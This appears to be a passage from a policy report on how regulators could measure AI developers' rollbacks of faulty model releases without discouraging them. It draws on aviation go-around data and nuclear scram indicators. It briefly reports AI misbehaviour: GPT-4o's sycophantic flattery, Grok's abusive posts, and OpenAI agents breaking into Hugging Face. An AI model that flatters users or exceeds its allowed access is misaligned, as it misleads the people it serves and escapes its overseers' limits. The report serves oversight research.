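In practice, a developer has options besides reversing a release or leaving the fault alone. Some of them would lower the count of reversals without the developer deciding to leave users exposed.

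The simplest alternative to a rollback is a **silent fix**, in which the developer trains a corrected version and releases it as an ordinary update, without formally reversing anything. Users are no worse off than after a rollback if the repair is quick and complete, but if it takes a week, they have a faulty model for that week when the previous version was available. Outsiders also lose the chance to learn what went wrong.

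A developer might also patch the system prompt instead of rolling the model back. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night as a stopgap and began the full rollback the next day. If rollbacks were being counted, it would have had a reason to wait and see whether the edit alone quietened the complaints. Such a patch can hide the most visible symptoms while leaving the underlying tendency in the weights, so it is perhaps the most dangerous substitute for a rollback.

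Counting reversals would give developers a reason to delay them. A developer near a threshold could wait until an old reversal dropped out of the reporting period. It could also wait for a competitor to announce a reversal first, as carmakers may do with recalls.

**Relabelling** changes how a reversal is recorded without changing what the developer does. A developer could call a withdrawal a retirement, or describe a rollback as the end of a trial it claims to have planned all along. The dispute at Nine Mile Point was about whether a cut in power was "planned", and AI developers would have at least as much room to argue, since they write their own release schedules. Developers could also keep reversals just below the threshold for being counted. If the rules counted only those that affected more than a fifth of users, some developers would presumably limit theirs to slightly fewer.

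A developer that wanted to avoid large, embarrassing reversals could switch to smaller, staged releases, which would be welcome. It could give each update to 1% of users, then 10%, and widen access only if nothing went wrong. But a plain count would give withdrawing an update from 1% of users the same weight as withdrawing it from all of them. More stages also give the developer more occasions to withdraw something, so the count could discourage staged releases.

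We can only guess which of these would be most common, because no regulator has yet counted AI reversals. Silent fixes and prompt patches seem the likeliest, since they are easy and engineers already use both for good reasons. A developer could evade the count without deciding to, by choosing the option that caused less trouble somewhat more often than before.

### Would a count matter beside bad publicity?

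A reasonable reply is that developers already face much stronger pressures than the indicator would add. A reversal can bring hostile headlines, angry customers and lost revenue, and so can a fault that stays in place. If those pressures make C equal to 20 and the indicator adds only 1, the developer's threshold for acting rises from 20% to 21%, which is too small a change to notice.

This is probably right for the famous cases. Once Grok was praising Hitler in public, xAI's main concern is very unlikely to have been appearing in a regulator's table. Publicity had made it very damaging to leave the fault alone, and any plausible K would have been small by comparison.

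The reply is weaker for faults that only the developer knows about. The public isn't demanding a fix, so H may be low, and a quiet rollback attracts no headlines, so C is low too. A modest charge can then be the largest deterrent to reversing. Companies need not announce reversals, so there may be many such cases, and these are the ones a mandatory log would add to the public record. The indicator would therefore have the most influence in cases the regulator doesn't already know about.

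K also depends on what the regulator does with the number. If officials only read and file it, K is close to zero. If a threshold automatically triggers an inspection, as in the reactor scheme, or if government buyers start to rank suppliers by the number, K could approach the cost of the reversal itself. The car recalls give reason to doubt that companies would ignore such differences. Carmakers already faced legal duties and large repair bills, yet the pattern of their announcements suggests that some also considered who would go first.

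The US government's order suspending Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 might seem to test this directly. Anthropic lost its newest models for more than two weeks because of a reported weakness. That is a far heavier penalty than any indicator would impose, and other developers could have concluded that it was safer to keep such findings to themselves.

The public record does not show that developers disclosed less because of the order. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face the following month, and it did not cite the order when it later explained its silence about the wiki incident. Its new reporting framework followed press coverage and the start of the EU's enforcement powers, so greater openness cannot be credited to the order either. Outsiders also cannot know which incidents a developer decided not to report. Some information is now going to different recipients, as Anthropic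 promised faster warnings about jailbreaks to officials but not to the public.

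## Building a measure that does not punish reversals

A regulator can avoid discouraging reversals by counting every serious fault that reached users, whether or not it led to a reversal, and then examining how the developer handled each one. Leaving a faulty model in service would then no longer improve the developer's figures. Aviation safety bodies take this approach to a decision that pilots also tend to avoid.

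### How aviation measures go-arounds

In a go-around, pilots abandon a landing and climb away to try again. Airlines require an aircraft to be at the right speed, on the right path and descending at the right rate by a set height above the runway. An approach that fails these criteria is unstable, and airlines normally require a go-around.

A low number of go-arounds (abandoned landings) could mean that crews fly well or that they land when they shouldn't. Safety researchers therefore look at the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, put that share at about 3%. Up to 4% of all approaches are unstable. At that rate, crews would abandon about 12 unstable approaches in every 10,000 approaches and land from the other 388. An airline whose crews abandoned every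 unstable approach would record about 400 go-arounds, so a plain count would make it look more than 30 times worse than an average airline.

The researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots about recent unstable approaches. Pilots who had landed anyway felt more pressure to land than those who went around, and less support for safety from their companies. They also thought a reprimand for landing was less likely. Pilots who went around were four times as likely to say another crew member had prompted the decision. The answers are recollections, so some pilots may have been justifying what they did.

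Airline managers knew little about how often their own crews complied with the go-around rule. Of the 128 in the study, 54 gave an estimate, and the average was 34%. Among those who reported a figure from their airline's flight-data programme, the average was 44%. The sample was small and some of these airlines may have done better than the rest, but the figures are hard to reconcile with an industry rate of 3%. An AI regulator should therefore calculate a developer's figures from the underlying records instead of accepting a percentage from its managers.

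In August 2026 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority told airlines that more crews were landing from unstable approaches. Its *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) says that continuing to land from one makes a later adverse event, such as a hard landing or tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. Many of these landings are still uneventful, which crews can mistake for proof that they had enough margin. A developer that leaves a doubtful model in service and hears no more complaints could make the same mistake.

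The notice says airlines should assure crews that a go-around will be "supported and never penalised". AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in an aviation magazine, also calls for a no-fault policy.

Crews reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis advised airlines against criteria that flag very low-risk approaches. Model reversals can also cause harm, such as by bringing back an older model's faults or breaking customers' products. These risks are a good reason to measure the response only to serious and critical faults.

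Aircraft record their speed and path on every approach, so an airline can find nearly all the unstable ones. The comparison with AI is limited because nobody has a complete list of faulty model updates, and an AI regulator would have to look for the missing ones.

### Scrams with complications

A different precedent comes from the nuclear industry, where the NRC counts all unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) and has a separate indicator for those that are harder to recover from. A scram can qualify for the second indicator because of problems with controlling the nuclear reaction, controlling pressure or stopping the turbine, power to emergency equipment, emergency injection of coolant, or the main water supply, or because operators need further emergency procedures. A plant is rated white on this indicator if it has more than one such scram in four quarters.

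The NRC introduced this indicator in 2007 to replace one for scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The old indicator's wording had led to many disputes. The NRC tested the new indicator on events from 2003 to mid-2006. Where there was enough information, it picked up every scram that the agency's other reviews had treated as significant.

In April 2026, Riti argued in the Nuclear Energy Institute's paper that the NRC should abolish its separate indicator for complicated scrams, because the plain count already includes them and inspectors follow up every unplanned scram. The threshold is not based on calculated risk. Differences in plant design, such as the type of water pump, can also cause a scram to meet the criteria without making it more dangerous. Four of the eight formal questions since 2022 about how to apply the NRC's indicators concerned the complicated-scram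 indicator.

The complicated-scram indicator adds no new events, as the paper says, but it can still add a signal. A plant with two complicated scrams in 7,000 critical hours scores 2 on both indicators, which is green on the plain scram count but white on the other. Riti answers that inspectors would investigate both scrams whatever the colour. That is a good argument where such inspections exist, but no AI regulator has inspectors who follow up every reversal.

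An AI regulator should copy the distinction between clean and messy shutdowns, but avoid creating a category of "complicated reversals" that companies could argue about for decades. It can get most of the same information by recording how long each fault lasted, whether the developer fully removed it, and whether it came back.

### The measures

All seven measures on the proposed sheet start from confirmed escaped defects, meaning serious or critical faults that the developer has admitted or someone else has reproduced.

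| Measure | Definition | Clock or period |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed escaped defects** | Number of defects, reversed or not, shown beside the number of major updates | Assign each defect to the update that introduced it, even if someone finds it much later |
| **Found first** | Share of defects that the developer identified before any outsider reported them | Compare the developer's first log entry with the earliest outside report |
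| **Time to first mitigation** | Time until the developer substantially reduced users' exposure | Start at the first credible sign, or at release if the sign came earlier. Stop when the step takes effect |
| **Time to reversal** | Time until no user is exposed | Same start. Stop when the last affected product is clear of the fault |
| **Share reversed within 72 hours** | Defects whose exposure ended in time, divided by all confirmed defects | Use the time to reversal |
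| **Repeats** | Defects that got through because a control failed in the same way as before | Look back 12 months or ten major updates, whichever is longer |
| **Overridden warnings** | Defects that staff or testers had warned about before release | From the start of testing to the decision to release |

Counting confirmed faults gives a developer the same total whether or not it reverses a faulty release, so the developer gains nothing by delaying a reversal. Requiring confirmation also protects developers that withdraw a model as a precaution. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the withdrawal stays in the log but does not enter any of the seven measures.

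The share of faults that the developer found before anyone else shows whether its monitoring works. This share should include only faults that the developer recognised after release. If staff noticed a problem before release and managers overruled them, the case belongs under overridden warnings. Otherwise a developer could release a model with a known fault and get credit for discovering it.

The measure uses two clocks, one for the first mitigation and one for the full reversal. If the regulator timed only the full reversal, a developer that edited the system prompt first would get no credit for protecting users in the meantime. Timing only the first mitigation would let the developer make a quick edit and stop there.

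The NRC's indicator for emergency facilities counts a facility problem only if it lasts more than 168 hours without any compensating measure, so a stopgap can remove an event from the count. This rule would be too lenient for AI. When X had a paywall on Grok's image tools in January 2026, people could still generate images without a subscription in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). At best, the paywall would count as the first mitigation, and the measure would keep tracking the time to full reversal.

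A model with hundreds of millions of users will always draw some complaints. A report should count as a credible sign of a problem if it describes behaviour specific enough to test and comes from staff, a researcher or several unconnected users. Timing should start when the report arrives, even if nobody at the company reads it for a week.

The 72-hour limit is a judgement. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o, so three days would normally leave time to investigate and decide. A critical fault needs a much shorter limit, perhaps a few hours. The regulator should also publish how long each reversal took, because under a single cut-off, a reversal after 73 hours counts the same as one after three months.

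A new version that repairs the fault should count towards the 72-hour share if independent tests show that it works. Users are then as safe as after a rollback, and a developer shouldn't have to choose a rollback just to improve its score. The log would still record the step as a fix.

Repeated faults and overridden warnings are worth measuring because they concern what happened before release. A repeated fault suggests that the developer didn't correct the weakness that let the earlier one through. An overridden warning suggests that the people approving the release had the information they needed but gave it too little weight, a problem that more testing would not fix.

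### Two developers with 40 updates each

Suppose two developers each release 40 major updates in a period. Developer A has six confirmed defects and reverses all of them, five within 72 hours. Developer B has seven and reverses two, both within 72 hours, but leaves the other five in place for longer.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Major updates | 40 | 40 |
| **Reversals (the raw count)** | **6** | **2** |
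| Confirmed escaped defects | 6 | 7 |
| Defects per major update | 15% | 17.5% |
| Share ever reversed | 100% | 29% |
| **Share reversed within 72 hours** | **83%** | **29%** |

Developer A is the better choice on safety grounds, even though it had six reversals to B's two. The two developers let nearly the same number of faults through, and A dealt with them far better.

The evidence is still thin. If A and B were equally likely to meet the 72-hour limit, a gap at least as unusual as five out of six against two out of seven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The gap in the share of faults ever reversed is stronger evidence, since one that unusual would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A regulator would have good reason to ask B about its five unreversed faults, but not to announce that A's response process is three times better.

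B could also improve its score by finding fewer faults. If it had confirmed only the two it reversed, it would have a perfect record of reversing faults on time. The share is therefore useful only alongside an independent search for faults.

The NRC dealt with a similar weakness in its indicator for emergency drills, which measures how often staff make the right decisions. A plant could have scored well by rehearsing one small team and using it in every drill. The agency therefore added an indicator for the share of key emergency staff who take part.

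For AI, the regulator could have outside testers examine a sample of each developer's updates. Comparing the testers' list of faults with the developer's gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose testers examine all 40 of B's updates and find four serious faults, two of which are among the seven on B's list. B has found half of the testers' four. If B's seven are also half of all the serious faults, the total is about 14. B and the testers have found nine between them, so both would have missed about five.

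The true total is probably higher than this, because obvious faults are easy for both sides to find. The estimate is also very rough, because there are so few faults.

### Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok on the same sheet

Single events cannot produce shares, but the same definitions can be applied to each of the three cases.

| Measure | Gemini images, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
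| Confirmed escaped defect | Fault confirmed, but probably minor, so logged and not counted | Yes, serious | Yes, serious |
| Found first | No | No, users complained first | Unclear |
| Time to first mitigation | About a day | Two to three days | At most 16 hours |
| Time to reversal | About a day | About four days | At most 16 hours, for public replies |
| Reversed within 72 hours | Yes | No | Yes |
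| Earlier failures of the same kind | None known | One, if the previous version was also sycophantic | Two, in February and May 2025 |
| Overridden warning | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

The times for Gemini start with the public complaints of 21 February. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* says only that the pictures went viral that week. If anyone complained to Google earlier, both times would be longer. The times for GPT-4o start with users' complaints on about 25 April.

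xAI described the discovery of Grok's fault in two ways, so it is unclear who found it. On the day of the failure, xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). In the later apology that Engadget quoted, xAI wrote that "we observed undesired responses". Both could be true, but a regulator should not credit xAI with finding the fault first without seeing its logs.

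A ranking by speed of reversal would put Grok first, even if time were counted from release. Its faulty update was live for 16 hours, compared with about five days for GPT-4o and nearly three weeks for Gemini. But Grok has the worst record of repeated failures. In February and May, xAI had blamed employees for changes to Grok's instructions that should not have reached users, and in July outdated instructions also reached users.

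Speed also depends on how visible a fault is. Grok's abuse was public, but GPT-4o flattered people in private conversations, so OpenAI had to work out from scattered complaints whether something was wrong.

### Thresholds that lead to questions

Crossing a threshold on this sheet should lead the regulator to ask questions, not to impose a fine. The numbers are small, and the same result can have an innocent explanation or a worrying one. An automatic fine would also give developers a strong reason to dispute every date and rating.

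Regulators have no history to base the thresholds on, but the NRC had the same problem with participation in emergency drills. It chose a generous threshold of 80%, which some of its inspectors thought too lenient to be meaningful, and agreed to test it in a pilot before deciding whether to change it.

An AI regulator could start with three triggers: a repeat, an overridden warning, or a 72-hour share below two-thirds. It should calculate the share only for developers with at least five confirmed defects, because with only two, a single slow reversal would look like a 50% failure rate. In the example, Developer A would pass this measure and Developer B would not.

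The number of confirmed defects should not have an automatic trigger, at least at first, because that would discourage developers from confirming faults. The number is still useful for following one developer over time and for checking whether the developer's 72-hour share is based on two faults or 20.

A developer that crossed a threshold would first explain the result in writing. If the explanation were inadequate, inspectors would ask for the records and test the preserved versions. The regulator would fine a developer only for false or missing records, or for leaving a serious fault in place after being told to act.

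Even if questions alone would not change a careless company, an inspection is a real burden because it takes up senior staff's time and may uncover breaches of other laws. Unlike with a count of reversals, a developer facing a confirmed fault can improve its 72-hour share only by reversing quickly.

### Protecting prompt reversals

The regulator could add an explicit promise, modelled on airlines' no-blame policies for go-arounds. If a developer voluntarily reversed a release within 72 hours of the first credible sign of a problem, reported the reversal and kept the withdrawn version for inspection, the regulator would not penalise the reversal or treat it as an admission of negligence. Government buyers would agree not to mark the developer down for it either.

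The promise would cover only the reversal. The defect behind it would still be recorded on the sheet, and people it had harmed could still seek compensation. Without this limit, a developer could release models carelessly and rely on quick withdrawals to avoid the consequences.

Repeat reversals and reversals that follow an overridden warning are harder to handle. Protecting them fully would excuse the worst decisions, but denying them protection could make a developer slow to reverse for fear of drawing attention to a warning it had ignored. A sensible compromise is to let the regulator investigate the earlier decision but treat a prompt reversal as a mitigating factor, so that the developer is better off reversing quickly than waiting.

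Aviation writers disagree about how to treat crews who landed when they should have gone around. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up every such landing without punishment, to learn why it happened. AIN's columnist is harsher, saying these landings point to deliberate rule-breaking, poor teamwork or a failure of leadership. The harsher view suits AI developers better than it suits pilots, because a company usually has hours or days to decide and can consult many people.

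The Civil Aviation Authority allows a captain to land from an unstable approach if a specific, identifiable hazard makes abandoning the landing more dangerous, but not because of schedule pressure or unease about the manoeuvre. A developer that keeps a faulty model in service should likewise have to record a specific danger in reversing the release, and lost revenue should not count. For example, the older version might have a worse security weakness, or an emergency service might depend on the new one.

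Even if the regulator did not penalize a reversal, the developer would still face other consequences, such as bad publicity and angry customers. The rise in unstable landings also suggests that telling people they won't be blamed is not enough to overcome habit and commercial pressure.

### How developers could game the numbers

**Starting the clock late** is probably the easiest way to improve a score. If the clock for GPT-4o started on 27 April, when OpenAI reached its own conclusion, the measured rollback time would be about two days, within the 72-hour limit. If it started with users' complaints two days earlier, the time would be about four days, over the limit. An inspector should search support messages, staff discussions and press reports from the weeks before the declared start, and start the clock at the earliest credible sign of a problem.

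**Downgrading severity** removes faults from the sheet. Developer B could call its five unreversed faults minor and report that it had reversed two out of two on time. Something similar happens in aviation. Crews are supposed to go around when an approach breaks one stability criterion, but Blajev and Curtis found that many flight-data programmes report an approach as unstable only when it breaks more than one, and that some give only a low-level alert until it breaks three.

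To check whether the developer is logging serious faults as minor, the regulator should have independent experts rate a random sample of the faults logged as minor, without showing them the developer's ratings. If they judged three out of 30 to be serious, and the developer had logged 200 minor faults, the count of serious faults would be about 20 too low.

**Splitting updates** lowers the defect rate by enlarging the denominator. Developer B has seven defects in 40 major updates, or 17.5%. If it divided each update into five parts and the same faults got through, it would have seven in 200, or 3.5%. The NRC accepts that a plant can raise its success rate on the drill indicator by holding more drills, because the extra practice makes staff better prepared, but extra version numbers don't benefit users.

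An inspector can group changes that came from the same training run or reached the same product within two weeks, then recalculate the rate. Developers could then keep releasing in small steps, which is often safer, without gaining a statistical advantage. Splitting a release does not affect the 72-hour share, which is two out of seven either way.

The other measures need different checks.

| Measure | How a developer could game it | What an inspector would do |
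|---|---|---|
| **Found first** | Log vague worries about every update and later present one as a discovery | Accept only entries that describe the fault precisely, and compare their times with incoming complaints |
| **Time to first mitigation** | Make a small prompt edit that hides the best-known examples | Run the original prompts and new ones like them on the versions before and after the edit |
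| **Time to reversal** | Remove the fault from the main app and leave it in another product | Test every product that used the faulty component |
| **Share reversed within 72 hours** | Leave slow cases unconfirmed | Take a sample of old, unresolved complaints and try to reproduce them |
| **Repeats** | Describe each cause so narrowly that no two match | Identify the control that failed, and compare that with earlier cases |
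| **Overridden warnings** | Discourage testers from putting doubts in writing | Interview testers privately, and compare their accounts with the release file |

The two Grok incidents show why the check on repeats matters. Wrong instructions reached users after an unauthorised edit in May and again after an accidental code change in July, and nobody stopped them either time. An inspector would record the July incident as a second failure of the same control, even if xAI said the causes were different.

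Overridden warnings are the hardest to check, because managers can discuss a tester's doubts without leaving a record. If a developer has no recorded warnings in 40 major updates, its models may have been excellent, or its testers may have learned not to object. The regulator should also ask how many warnings led the developer to delay or change a release, since a developer that listens to its testers should have some examples.
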